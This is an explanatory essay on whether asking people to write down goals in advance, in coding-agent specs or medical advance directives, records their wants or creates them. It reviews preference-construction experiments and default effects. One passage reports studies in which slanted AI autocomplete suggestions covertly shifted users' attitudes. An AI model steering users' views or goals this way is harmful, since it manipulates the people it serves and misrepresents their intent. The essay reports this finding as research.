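# Does Requiring Upfront Written Goals Change the Goals People Hold?

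## What can happen when a goal is written down

Many institutions ask people to write down what they want before anyone acts on it. A hospital may ask a patient which treatments to withhold in some future illness. A coding agent (an AI system that plans, writes and tests software with little supervision) may ask a customer to approve a page of requirements before it produces any code. The page may record what the person wanted all along, but some people have no settled wish until they are asked, and others may want something different afterwards. Whoever acts next usually assumes that the person already wanted what the page describes.

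Take an invented case. Joan asks a coding agent for a household budgeting app. Before building anything, the agent drafts a page of goals, which Joan must edit and approve. She approves these five lines:

- Keep all bank data on the phone.
- Reduce total monthly spending.
- Put 10 percent of income into savings each month.
- Show each partner's spending separately.
- Send a summary every Sunday.

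Joan's page is a specification, or spec, which is a written statement of what a system should do and how to tell whether it has done it. Work is spec-first when someone writes and approves the spec before an agent starts to build. Piskala (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development*, argues for this with the request "Add photo sharing to my app", which leaves an agent to guess the file formats, the size limits and who may delete a picture. A few sentences of specification settle all of that. The practice has spread quickly. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 spec files in 73,030 public code repositories, nearly all from 2025 or later. The tools differ a good deal, but according to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) they share the premise that intent expressed in ordinary language should become a lasting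 document between people and agents.

Advance directives are an older example from medicine. An advance directive states what medical care a person wants, or who should decide for them, if they lose the capacity to decide. It has no effect until then, according to the National Institute on Aging. A living will covers treatments such as dialysis or tube feeding, while a health care proxy names a decision-maker. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets adults refuse a specified treatment in advance, and withdraw or alter the refusal later. Once the patient has lost capacity, a valid and applicable refusal has effect "as if he had made it" when the question of treatment arises. Joan can complain if she opens her app and dislikes it, but the patient can no longer object, so nobody may ever notice that the document was wrong.

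### Held goals and stated goals

Joan's held goal is what she wants, as her choices and judgements reveal it across different ways of asking. Her stated goal is what a reader would think she wants from the text alone. The first definition requires different ways of asking because any single answer can mislead. Nuseibeh and Easterbrook, in *Requirements Engineering*, point out that experts often know things they cannot introspect on, so what they tell an analyst may not match what they do. Joan has a settled goal about bank data if she tells an interviewer that she won't link her bank account to an app, turns down a discount for linking it, and rejects a finished product that requires it, but not if her answer changes with the wording of the question. Many cases fall in between. Psychologists call a preference constructed when a person works it out at the moment of asking, and Hoeffler and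 Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, place most researchers between that view and the economist's assumption that preferences already exist.

Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to say what they want, such as a form, an interview or an agent's questions. Requirements engineers, who specialise in working out what a system is for, prefer this word to "capture". Nuseibeh and Easterbrook say that "capture" suggests requirements already exist and can be collected just by asking the right questions. Elicitation can end in five ways.

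| Outcome | Was there a settled goal before? | Does the text match it? | What does the person hold afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Yes | Yes | The same goal |
| Misstatement | Yes | No | The original goal |
| Formation | No | Nothing to match | The goal in the text |
| Alteration | Yes | Usually not | A different goal, because of the writing |
| Passing answer | No | Nothing to match | Not the goal in the text |

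These outcomes apply to single goals, so one page can contain all of them. Joan's does.

The line about bank data records a goal she already held. She had refused for years to link her accounts to anything, and she still refuses a month after approving the page.

Since last winter, Joan has wanted to stop paying overdraft fees. The agent wrote this down incorrectly as "reduce total monthly spending", which sounded close enough, and she didn't correct it. A month later, she still judges the app by whether it warned her before a bill bounced.

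Formation occurs when a person comes to hold a goal they didn't have before. For example, a woman had never thought about a savings rate until the agent proposed 10 percent. She now moves the money on payday without a reminder and has turned down a holiday that would have used some of it.

Joan's goal of separate spending is an alteration. She and her husband had long pooled their money and agreed not to track who spent what. The draft included a proposal to separate their spending, and in the form's box for reasons she typed something about both of them staying accountable. She now wants separate spending even when they do the accounts on paper.

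The Sunday summary is a passing answer. She picked a day because the field was compulsory, and she deletes the emails unread.

A document captures intent when it records a goal the person already had, and manufactures intent when writing it forms or alters a goal. Manufacturing intent isn't necessarily bad for the person; Joan may be very glad of her savings. An incorrect text isn't enough to show that intent was manufactured, because a misstatement leaves the person's wants unchanged.

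*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a human-computer interaction review of 198 interactive AI systems, draws a similar division based on what each design assumes about the details a user leaves out. The user may have a definite answer but not have conveyed it, in which case the written goal may misstate it. The user may care about the answer but form it only when alternatives appear. Or any reasonable choice may do, as with Joan's summaries. An agent's follow-up question looks the same in all these cases, so a transcript will not show which one applied. The review also found that current systems almost never distinguish tentative preferences from firm commitments, just as Joan's firm view about her bank data and her casual answer about Sundays each get one bullet point.

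### Telling the outcomes apart

Suppose a researcher randomly gives 1,000 people like Joan one of two forms. On one form the savings line is already ticked, which makes it the default, the option that takes effect if the person does nothing. On the other it is blank. Suppose 70 percent of the people with the ticked form end up with a savings goal on their page, compared with 30 percent of the others. Random assignment makes the two groups alike apart from the form, so the form changed the text for many people. But the percentages don't show what happened to those people. Some may have had a settled wish not to save and overlooked the tick (misstatement). Others may have had no view and acquired one, or had no view and forgotten the matter by evening.

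To learn whether writing goals down changed the goals people hold, a researcher has to measure those goals again later, using a different method, and compare the results with those of people who wrote nothing. The delay gives passing answers time to disappear. The method should differ because the same form may push people toward the same answers again, or they may remember what they wrote. Offering them a choice between two working apps would be better. The comparison is needed because goals also change for other reasons. For example, someone might start saving because they got a raise.

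In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people what they wanted in a sweater, one feature at a time for ten features. Anyone unsure could ask for examples or a technical explanation and then try again. Every participant needed help on at least one feature, which is decent evidence that they had no answer ready for it. People went on to write a preference in 85 percent of cases after examples and 75 percent after explanations. The study can't show whether they had formed lasting preferences or were giving passing answers, because it counted any non-empty reply as a preference and reports no follow-up. The paper's model of shoppers also assumes that preferences never fade once formed, which Saracay and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification.

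To detect whether writing down a goal changes it, researchers need to measure the goal before the writing as well as after. The best model for this is a study from political psychology. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) had 140 people at Lund University mark their agreement with 12 policy statements on a tablet. The experimenter then went over four answers with each person, including two that the software had secretly moved to the opposite side of the scale. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to explain them aloud. Everyone rated the issues again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week. Attitudes shifted towards the false answers and stayed shifted, considerably more so among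 people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the result. The unaltered statements show how far opinions drift without interference. However, the later measure was another rating scale, so memory of the false answer may account for some of the shift. The experiment also tested planted errors, so it is less direct evidence about people who write down their goals honestly.

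Measuring goals beforehand has a drawback, because the first measurement also asks people about their goals. French, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement*, report that questions about a behaviour produce small changes in that behaviour. Medical trials can often ignore this effect, but it matters in a study of whether asking changes goals. One remedy they describe is the Solomon four-group design, which randomises who gets the opening questions as well as who gets the treatment. In Joan's case, people would be assigned to answer baseline questions, write a page of goals, do both in that order, or do neither. Comparing page-writers with non-writers among people who skipped the baseline gives the effect of the page alone. If the effect differs among those who took the baseline, the opening questions were interfering.

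There is a subtler trap in before-and-after comparisons. Imagine that Joan rates a list of possible goals and gives "save 10 percent" and "repay the car loan early" a 7 each. She puts the savings goal on the page and drops the loan. A week later she rates them again, and savings has gone up while the loan has gone down. It looks as if choosing changed what she wants, but it needn't have. Write each rating as *r* = *u* + *e*, where *u* is how much she really wants the goal and *e* is random error that averages zero. Two equal ratings can hide unequal values of *u*, and she will tend to choose the goal with the higher one. The second rating comes with fresh errors, so on average

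*r*₂(chosen) − *r*₂(dropped) = *u*(chosen) − *u*(dropped) > 0,

although *u* never moved. The choice revealed a difference that the first rating had missed.

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, raised this objection against half a century of experiments on choice and attitude change. In their control condition, people rate everything twice and choose only afterwards, so choosing cannot cause any gap between the two ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, later showed that the general proof behind the objection was wrong as stated, though a narrower version holds. The problem remains in practice, because the gap does appear in the control condition. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, pooled four studies that dealt with the problem and found an effect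 of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier summary of the literature. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled 43 corrected studies and found an effect of 0.40. Choosing does seem to change preferences, but by less than the older designs suggested, and a study of written goals without such a control would probably also overstate the effect of writing them down.

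### Asking, asking early, and writing

An agent that requires a written spec asks Joan what she wants, does so before she has seen any app, and makes her compose or approve sentences. Studies often treat these as a single event, but each could affect her goals without the others.

Timing matters because some wants depend on information that people don't have yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, includes "triggered preferences". A runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates in shoes can't ask for them, even when questioned directly. The wish forms when the agent mentions a shoe that has one. Similarly, Joan may start to want the app to flag forgotten subscriptions once she sees that an app can do it. A page she approves on the first day will lack that request, however carefully she thinks.

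There is some evidence that writing with suggested text changes people's attitudes more than only reading it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments, with 2,582 participants in all, in which people wrote about public questions while an AI system offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. In a survey afterwards, their attitudes had moved towards the slant, and further than when people saw the suggestions as static text. A control group showed no such shift, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. Joan's situation is uncomfortably similar, since agents draft most specs and people correct them. But the survey came straight after the task, and an opinion on a public issue is not a goal for one's own software.

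A cleaner experiment would have everyone try the same prototype and randomly assign them to four groups. One group would answer no questions, one would answer questions aloud after trying the prototype, one would answer the same questions aloud beforehand, and one would answer them in writing beforehand. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of being asked, comparing the second and third would show the effect of timing, and comparing the last two would show the effect of writing. Agarwal and colleagues propose a related test for software, in which developers write a spec and give it to the agent, write one and withhold it, or write none. If developers who withhold their spec still get better results than those who write none, the benefit came from the effect of writing on the developer. That would not yet show that their goals changed, because writing may have helped them express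 an old goal more clearly, so the test would also need to measure what each developer wants afterwards.

People who write their goals down differ beforehand from people who don't, so comparing the two groups doesn't show what writing does. Agarwal and colleagues found that developers mostly save specs for large new features, and that some who had only a vague idea built a prototype first. Developers who write specs may therefore have started with clearer goals, which would look steadier a month later even if the writing had done nothing. Similarly, a patient who already has strong views about ventilators has more reason to fill in an advance directive. The bias can also run the other way, when people make lists because they are unsure. Agarwal and colleagues, whose interviewees were volunteers, accordingly claim only associations. Randomising who has to write solves the problem, provided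 the researcher analyses everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who were supposed to write but left the page blank. Dropping them would again leave only willing writers in the writing group.

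## Whether people have settled goals before they are asked

Written goals can record or misstate what someone wants only if that person wanted something definite before being asked. Economists have mostly assumed that people do. In the standard theory, a person can rank the options, and equivalent ways of asking should produce the same ranking, a property called procedure invariance. Similarly, you can find the heavier of two parcels by putting them on opposite sides of a pan balance or by weighing each one separately, and the result will be the same. Slovic uses this comparison in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), a review of some 25 years of experiments in which two ways of measuring what people want gave different rankings.

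*Trust me; I know what I am doing*, a paper on health decisions, describes an imaginary patient who says she would rather have surgery than physiotherapy but would pay more for the physiotherapy. Joan's wish for private bank data counted as a settled goal because it stayed the same across several ways of asking. By that standard, the patient has no settled goal in this choice.

### Two bets worth the same amount

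Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic produced the classic version of this result with pairs of bets. They ran one of their studies on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas, with chips worth 25 cents each. A typical pair was:

- a likely small win, with an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24
- an unlikely large win, with a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5

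Over many plays the two bets pay the same on average:

(11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

(2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) ≈ 13.2 − 4.2 = 9 chips

Each player first chose which bet to play and later named the lowest price they would accept for each one. The choices split about evenly between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, but players put the higher price on the unlikely large win about 88 percent of the time. Even among those who had chosen the likely small win, 87 percent asked more for the other bet, a pattern psychologists call a preference reversal.

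The bets have equal average value, so choosing either one was not a mistake. Random error does not explain the pattern either. If players had been indifferent and had answered more or less at random, about half of those who chose the likely win should have priced it higher than the other bet, and far fewer did.

An inconsistency like this can cost money. Suppose a player prefers the likely win but values it at 8 chips and the unlikely win at 20. An experimenter sells her the unlikely win for 20 chips, lets her swap it for the likely win, which she prefers, and then buys that back for 8. She has lost 12 chips, holds no bet, and could repeat the same trades. According to Slovic, some people in the early studies stuck to their answers even though this made them "money pumps".

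Economists disliked this finding. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters were psychologists and might have made people behave oddly. They then ran their own version, with economists in charge, special payments to encourage care, and the option of saying that the bets were equally good, but the reversals remained. Another team raised the stakes. Robert Reilly put the money on a desk in front of each participant, which made reversals somewhat less common, though many remained. Experiments in the 1990s finally eliminated them by having people trade repeatedly in a market where they saw the results and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent.

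The two questions may give different answers because people's preferences run in a circle, so that they like A more than B, B more than C, and C more than A. Or the price someone puts on a bet may not match what they would give up for it in a straight choice. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman told these apart by adding a sum of cash that lay between a person's two prices. If the player who priced the unlikely win at 20 chips would rather have 14 chips than the bet, her price was too high by the standard of her own choices. In their study, between 40 and 50 percent of people's responses showed the reversal. About 10 percent of the reversals were circular, and the rest came from a mismatch between prices and choices, mostly because people put too high a price on the unlikely large win. As Slovic notes, this shows that prices and choices differ, but not that the choice is the true preference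 and the price a mistake.

The most likely explanation is that a question about price draws attention to amounts already stated in money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust down too little for the risk. If so, reversals should be rarer when the prizes aren't money. The rate did fall, from 41 percent to 24 percent, when the prizes were things like a week's cinema pass or dinner for two.

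The same thing happens with more ordinary wants than bets. Irwin and colleagues asked people to choose between better air quality and a better computer, and also to put a cash value on each. In 41 percent of cases, people chose the cleaner air but put a higher value on the computer. Choosing probably made them look for good reasons, and clean air supplies nobler ones, while pricing reminded them that computers are things people buy. *Unpacking privacy* describes an experiment by Benndorf and Normann in which people put significantly different values on their personal information depending on whether they took part in an auction or got a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This is a milder problem, since the amounts differed but no ranking was reversed, but it would still affect a spec that asked Joan how much privacy was worth to her.

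### How much is there before the question

Slovic thinks that people often build their preferences when they are asked for them, using whatever strategy the question suggests. He opens his review with a story from Tversky and Richard Thaler about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third, with whom Slovic sides, says "They ain't nothing till I call them." His claim concerns choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, homes and surgical treatments. Choices about software fit that description for most people. *Preferences as fairness judgments*, which discusses surveys about the features people want in a health app, similarly doubts that respondents have a stable ranking to report, because working out a complete and consistent one is a huge mental burden.

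If Slovic is right, people who design questionnaires are helping respondents build a defensible view, when they thought they were uncovering an existing one. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, compare them to architects instead of archaeologists. A view built this way may not last long. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, found that shifts in preference faded within a week, or even within 15 minutes.

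Still, a reversal shows less than the umpire's remark suggests. The casino players had no firm ranking of those two bets, but presumably all of them would rather have won chips than lost them. Baruch Fischhoff's "Value elicitation: Is there anything in there?" (1991) describes a range of possibilities that allows for both. At one extreme, people have articulated values, so they have a ready answer to any question and the interviewer only has to ask it clearly. At the other, they have only a few basic values and must derive everything else from them. In between, people have thought through some aspects of an issue without reaching an overall view. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, lean towards the basic end. They point out that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation, so people have to work out specific preferences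 from more basic values, using cues from their surroundings that may help them, manipulate them or do neither.

Joan may have wanted for years to stop worrying about money. To turn that wish into the goal "put 10 percent of income into savings each month", she has to decide that saving would ease the worry, that a fixed share is better than a fixed sum, and that the share should be 10 percent. At each step, a different question could lead her to a different decision without changing her basic wish. An agent can err by treating 10 percent as something she has always wanted, or by continuing to offer alternatives to a person who already knew what she wanted and talking her out of it.

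Plott drew a more optimistic conclusion from the experiments. His discovered preference hypothesis (1996) holds that people have stable preferences but act on them poorly in unfamiliar situations, where they respond impulsively. With practice, incentives and feedback, their choices come to reflect what they wanted all along. The market experiments that eliminated reversals fit this hypothesis well, as does a study by van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) of the Allais paradox, a well-known inconsistency in how people choose between gambles. People became more consistent when they saw how their gambles turned out, but not when they only repeated the choices. *Rethinking value elicitation for personal consequential decisions* (1999) takes a similar position on personal decisions, agreeing with the organisation theorist James March that people discover their values best by choosing and experimenting.

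Practice would also make people more consistent even if they had no preferences to discover. Traders who lose money in a market by being inconsistent have a reason to pick an answer and stick to it, whether or not they held it at the start. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could randomly assign people different early experiences and then let them all practise. The groups' preferences should converge if practice uncovers existing ones, but remain different if it only reinforces whatever came first.

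In *Will I Like A "Medium" Pillow?* (2008), Itamar Simonson also defends existing preferences. He thinks people can have what he calls inherent preferences long before anything tests them. He accepts that context often affects choices but argues that the experiments exaggerate how much people construct their preferences. In his view, much of the evidence reflects the difficulty of judging absolute amounts and trade-offs. People can't easily say what a feature is worth on its own, so they rely on whatever comparison is available. He gives the example of a pillow that he liked immediately, although he had been content with how he slept before he came across it. He suspected that the liking had been dormant in him all along.

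Kivetz, Netzer and Schrift (2008), in *The Synthesis of Preference*, agree with much of this but think the stable part of a preference is more general. Nobody could have had an inherent preference for the Nintendo Wii's motion-sensitive controller before encountering one, they say, but someone could have had a disposition towards lifelike games. They also point out that some of the best evidence that preferences are constructed depends on preferences people already had. For example, shoppers become more likely to buy a product when a shop adds a decoy that is slightly worse in every respect, but only if they already agree about what counts as worse.

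Kivetz and colleagues discuss a formula from Tversky and Simonson that puts both influences together:

*V*(*x*, *S*) = *v*(*x*) + *θ* *g*(*x*, *S*)

Here *V* is how attractive option *x* looks in a particular setting *S*, which includes the other options on offer. The term *v*(*x*) is what the person brings to the choice, *g*(*x*, *S*) is what the setting adds, and *θ* is the weight of the setting. When *θ* is close to zero, the person gives much the same answer in every setting, as Joan does about her bank data. When it is large, changing the other options can change the answer. The formula describes choices without explaining how people make them. The question "Are preferences constructed?" has no single answer because *θ* can differ between people and between the goals one person writes down.

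Their main reservation is that it's hard to see what evidence could show whether Simonson had a dormant liking for that pillow or something about the shop produced that liking on the spot. They add that a preference can look stable because a person keeps rebuilding it in the same surroundings. Another reply, *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008), is more critical. It argues that research on construction had already dealt with stability, that constructed preferences can be stable, and that "inherent" is unclear.

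Part of this disagreement is over what "constructed" means. *Values and preferences* (2011), a literature review, distinguishes two senses. Sometimes researchers mean that a preference changes with the context, and sometimes that a person calculates it while making the choice. The review argues that all preferences are constructed in the first sense, because context affects almost every part of a judgement. For the second sense, the useful question is how much a person calculates, which depends on their goals, their mental capacity at the time and their experience.

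People can work out an answer on the spot and still give the same answer every time. Joan may need a moment to decide whether she would pay £3 a month for an app that prevents two £20 overdraft fees a year, but she will say yes, and she would say yes again next week if someone put the question differently. A man may name his favourite drink without thinking, yet say lemonade in August and whisky in December. Whether an answer varies matters more than whether the person calculated it when judging if a page records a goal. A goal that Joan works out afresh each time is still settled if she reliably reaches the same one, though the questions have to differ enough to show that she would.

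### Orderly answers from an arbitrary start

Invented goals do not necessarily clash with the rest of what a person wrote. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found evidence for this in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), using prices. They showed 55 MBA students six products, including a cordless keyboard, a cordless trackball, some chocolates and two bottles of wine. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of the answers could lead to real purchases, so the students had a reason to be honest.

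The digits had nothing to do with the products, yet students whose digits were above the median offered 57 to 107 percent more than the rest, depending on the product. The top fifth of students by digits offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the bottom fifth offered $16. But the students' relative values made sense, since nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the fine wine than for the ordinary one.

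In another experiment, people listened to an unpleasant sound for 30 seconds. One group considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and another considered the same question for 50 cents. Both groups then said how much they would need to be paid to hear sounds of various lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Both groups asked for more for longer sounds, so one person's prices would look reasonable on their own. Only comparing the groups shows that the prices were influenced by an arbitrary starting number.

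Ariely and his colleagues also had groups bid against each other over several rounds, which is close to the test of Plott's hypothesis described above. Bids within each group converged, but groups that had started from different numbers continued to bid different amounts. This looks more like practice reinforcing people's first answers than revealing preferences they already had.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had very weak effects on how much people valued ordinary goods and no effect on how much they valued lotteries. When Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the experiment with sounds, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant. So a stray number is unlikely to triple what Joan wants to save. But the original experiments show that a person's answers can be consistent because they all follow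 from the same first answer, so consistency is weaker evidence that the person had a goal before being asked.

Suppose the agent had suggested that Joan save 20 percent instead of 10. She might have planned a bigger emergency fund and a smaller restaurant budget, and the finished page would have been just as coherent. If she consistently gives up restaurant meals to save money, that is decent evidence that she cares more about savings, but not much evidence that 10 percent is the right amount. This fits Simonson's point that people handle comparisons better than absolute values. Specs contain many absolute values, such as how many seconds a page may take to load or how many days to keep a backup. Someone has to supply the first number for each, and a default can do this as well as a suggestion can.

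### When a settled goal is likely

Hoeffler and Ariely studied what makes preferences settle. In their first experiment, 84 undergraduates earned money by listening to irritating sounds, which differed in loudness, length and the number of points they paid. The researchers picked this task because nobody arrives with opinions about it. Some students began by reading descriptions of the sounds, and some also heard them. Others made easy choices, in which one sound was the same as the other but paid less. The rest made hard choices, such as whether to put up with a louder sound for more points. Everyone then made 45 further choices and finally divided 100 points among the sounds according to how much they liked each one. The researchers counted how often the earlier choices contradicted the final scores.

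Contradictions became rarer with practice. Among the students who had begun by hearing the sounds without choosing, they fell from 35 percent of the first nine choices to 21 percent of the last nine. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices settle preferences fastest, but the evidence for this is thin, since the total number of contradictions didn't differ significantly in any of their planned comparisons. The results on confidence were clearer. Students who had started with easy choices felt surer of their preferences than those who had started with hard ones, but were no more consistent. They seem to have learned from the easy start that choosing was easy. An easy form might likewise make customers more confident in their answers without making their preferences more settled.

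In a later experiment, 39 students each chose a microwave oven from a set of three, twelve times. They became faster and more confident as they went, and the share of choices that contradicted their final ratings fell from 60 percent in the first half to 49 percent in the second. Random choices would have contradicted the ratings about two-thirds of the time, so the early choices were only slightly better than chance. Some of the improvement may have occurred because the later choices were made closer in time to the ratings. Since about half of the later choices still contradicted the ratings, a dozen quick choices evidently didn't give the students settled views about microwaves.

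Hoeffler and Ariely also distinguish this settling from acquiring a taste. Preferences settle when experience makes people more certain about a trade-off, such as how much they value a light pushchair. People acquire a taste when experience changes what they want, as when someone who hated their first bitter beer now orders nothing else. An experienced person's goal may therefore be firm but different from the one they started with.

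The experiments suggest that people are more likely to have a settled goal when the subject is familiar, when they have chosen between concrete options that forced them to give something up, and when they have done so repeatedly and seen the results. Fischhoff adds that it helps if the question comes in a form they already know. Familiarity with the general subject isn't enough. The casino players, for example, knew about gambling, but probably few had ever put a selling price on a bet.

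Joan may have settled goals about her bank, her husband and her overdraft, because she knows them. But she has never commissioned software, or had to choose between an app that sorts her spending automatically but makes mistakes and one that gets everything right but takes ten minutes every evening. If the agent asks whether accuracy or convenience matters more, she'll probably say accuracy, because it sounds more responsible. If she used both apps for a fortnight, she might keep the one that sorts automatically.

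Martin, for example, has commissioned three stock systems for a chain of hardware shops. For the first, he insisted on live stock counts, and his staff had to scan every item twice to keep them accurate. For the second, he accepted counts that updated overnight, which lost him a few sales but freed his staff from the extra scanning. He made the same choice for the third. When Martin writes "update stock overnight" in a spec, he is very probably recording a goal he already held, because he has tried both options and chosen overnight updates twice.

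Martin's experience would have taught him much less if he had signed off three specs and moved to another job before anyone used the systems, because he would have had no feedback. If he had always filled in the same supplier's template, his answers might match from one project to the next only because of the template, which is the possibility that Kivetz and colleagues raise. His experience also doesn't cover everything in the next spec. He has never used a system that orders stock by itself when it predicts a shortage, so in deciding whether the new one should, he is as much a beginner as Joan, although after three projects he may not feel like one.

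## How a form's defaults, order and wording shape the answer

Suppose Martin's next supplier sends a form asking whether the new system should reorder stock automatically, and "yes" is already ticked. He has no settled view, so he may leave it ticked. People do this even when much is at stake, including when they are seriously ill.

In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* (2013), Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues randomly gave 132 outpatients one of three advance directives. The patients had incurable chest diseases, mostly lung cancer or chronic lung disease, and had never written a directive. The directives were real legal documents, which each patient had to sign in front of two witnesses or a notary.

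All three forms let patients put relief of pain and suffering first (comfort-oriented care), put living longer first, or leave the overall goal open. One form had an X already marking comfort, another had an X marking life extension, and the third had no marks. Patients who disagreed with an X could cross it out and initial a different line.

Among patients who returned a completed form, 77 percent chose comfort when it was pre-ticked, 61 percent when nothing was, and 43 percent when life extension was pre-ticked. Refusals of a feeding tube followed the same pattern, at 54 percent on the comfort form, 45 percent on the unmarked form and 26 percent on the life-extension form. The differences for intensive care, ventilators and dialysis were in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance.

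The ticked option also came first on the page. The unmarked form listed comfort first, as the comfort form did, so the 16 points between 77 and 61 reflect the X alone. The 18 points between 61 and 43 reflect both the X and the order.

### How many patients followed the form

Each patient filled in only one form, so nobody saw an individual give different answers on different forms. The group percentages still allow an estimate, using reasoning that Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, set out formally. Assume that a tick never pushes anyone away from the ticked option. Then the 43 percent who chose comfort despite a tick beside life extension would also have chosen it on the comfort form. Similarly, the 23 percent who passed over comfort when it was ticked would have passed over it on the life-extension form too. The rest went whichever way the form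 pointed:

100 − 43 − 23 = 34 percent

Halpern and colleagues counted patients who chose life extension together with those who left the goal open, so the 23 percent did not all want to live as long as possible.

If some people react against ticks, the 34 percent is too low. Suppose 5 percent of patients always choose the opposite of the ticked option. To produce the same results, 38 percent would have to choose comfort on both forms, 18 percent would have to choose it on neither, and 39 percent would have to follow the tick. The answer would then depend on the form for 44 percent of patients (39 + 5).

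Goldin and Reck need two more assumptions to infer what people want from what they choose. The first is that people who would give the same answer on both forms want what they chose. The second is that the form doesn't change what anyone wants, which may not hold here because ticking a box might create or change a goal. The 34 percent is therefore an estimate of the share of answers that depended on the form, regardless of what the patients wanted before or after filling it in.

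The estimate also requires the patients who returned each form to be comparable. Random assignment made the groups comparable at the start, but only 95 of the 132 patients (72 percent) returned a form, and someone who disliked seeing comfort ticked might not have done so. The published percentages fit 20 of 26 patients choosing comfort on the comfort form, 20 of 33 on the unmarked form and 15 of 35 on the life-extension form. With groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 34 percent estimate runs from roughly 11 to 57, even before allowing for the missing forms. In the worst case, everyone missing from the comfort group would have rejected comfort and everyone missing from the life-extension group would have chosen it. Comfort would then have been less popular in the comfort group (50 percent) than in the life-extension group (about 58 percent).

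That is very unlikely, but it shows how much the result depends on the people who didn't reply. Halpern and colleagues also analysed everyone in their assigned group (an intention-to-treat analysis), counting patients who returned nothing as not choosing comfort. By that count, 50 percent of patients given the comfort form chose comfort, compared with 47 percent given the unmarked form and 31 percent given the life-extension form. Halpern and colleagues think this understates the effect, because it assumes that none of the missing patients wanted comfort. The figures are still a fair measure of how many comfort directives a clinic will get back if it hands out each form.

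The results also provide little evidence about people with firm views. The recruiting nurse had to turn away 391 of 704 patients because they already had a directive, and this group probably included many of the people who had thought hardest about the subject.

### What patients did when they learned about the ticks

After a patient returned a form, a researcher phoned to explain what defaults were and how the other versions differed, then read the patient's choices back and asked whether they wanted to change any. According to Medical Xpress (2013), the directives went into patients' medical records only after this call. Two of the 95 patients decided to reconsider, but neither changed a care choice. One changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent in a new form. Halpern and colleagues concluded that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preferences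 about care at the end of life.

A patient who stood by a ticked answer may have had no goal before and adopted the one on the form. That would be formation, the possibility that should worry anyone who shares the concern in *Nudges and hard choices*, a philosophical paper that urges care about how nudges affect momentous choices. But the patient may instead have found both plans acceptable and seen no reason to switch. Or he may have been reluctant to reopen the matter, because the conversation was about his own death and a new directive would presumably have needed witnesses again. In that case he may still have wanted something different from what the form said, and its answer would be a misstatement.

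Two months later, patients in all three groups rated their satisfaction with their planning above 4.5 out of 5 on average. This doesn't help distinguish between the explanations, because people can be glad to have finished an unpleasant task whatever they wrote.

A second form would help show whether patients had adopted the goal on their first form. A month later, an interviewer who hasn't seen the directive could describe a specific crisis, such as severe pneumonia, and hand the patient a new form with a randomly chosen option ticked. Patients who had adopted the first form's goal would stick to it, even if they had to cross out the new tick. Patients who found both options acceptable would tend to follow the new tick. Patients who had merely been reluctant to reopen the matter would choose what they had wanted from the start, so neither tick would predict their answers. The trial did not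 include this test.

The closest evidence comes from hypothetical choices. Kressel and Chapman (2007), in *The Default Effect in End-of-Life Medical Treatment Preferences*, had college students complete living wills online. In one experiment, 182 students ticked treatments they would want, ticked treatments they would want withheld, or made an explicit choice about each. In another, 51 students read a sample living will and then wrote their own. The forms and samples strongly influenced what students put in their living wills, but not how they responded to medical scenarios afterwards. Most of the preferences in the living wills therefore seem to have been temporary.

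The effect lasted longer in *Warning*, by Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues. University alumni and newspaper readers, with an average age of about 50, filled in a hypothetical advance directive with either comfort or life extension already ticked. Some learned about the ticks only after filling it in. Everyone then completed the directive again with nothing ticked. Among those who learned late, people whose first form had comfort ticked refused 47 percent of five life-prolonging treatments on that form, compared with 30 percent for those whose form had life extension ticked. On the clean form, the figures were 47 and 36 percent, so about two-thirds of the gap remained, although people now knew about the ticks and had to enter every answer afresh.

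Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that the tick may have changed how people thought about the choice. They also suggest that people may have wanted to be consistent, or may not have bothered to think again. Their participants answered the same questions twice, whereas Kressel and Chapman's students moved on to a different kind of question. This difference may explain why the effect persisted in Loewenstein and colleagues' study but disappeared in Kressel and Chapman's.

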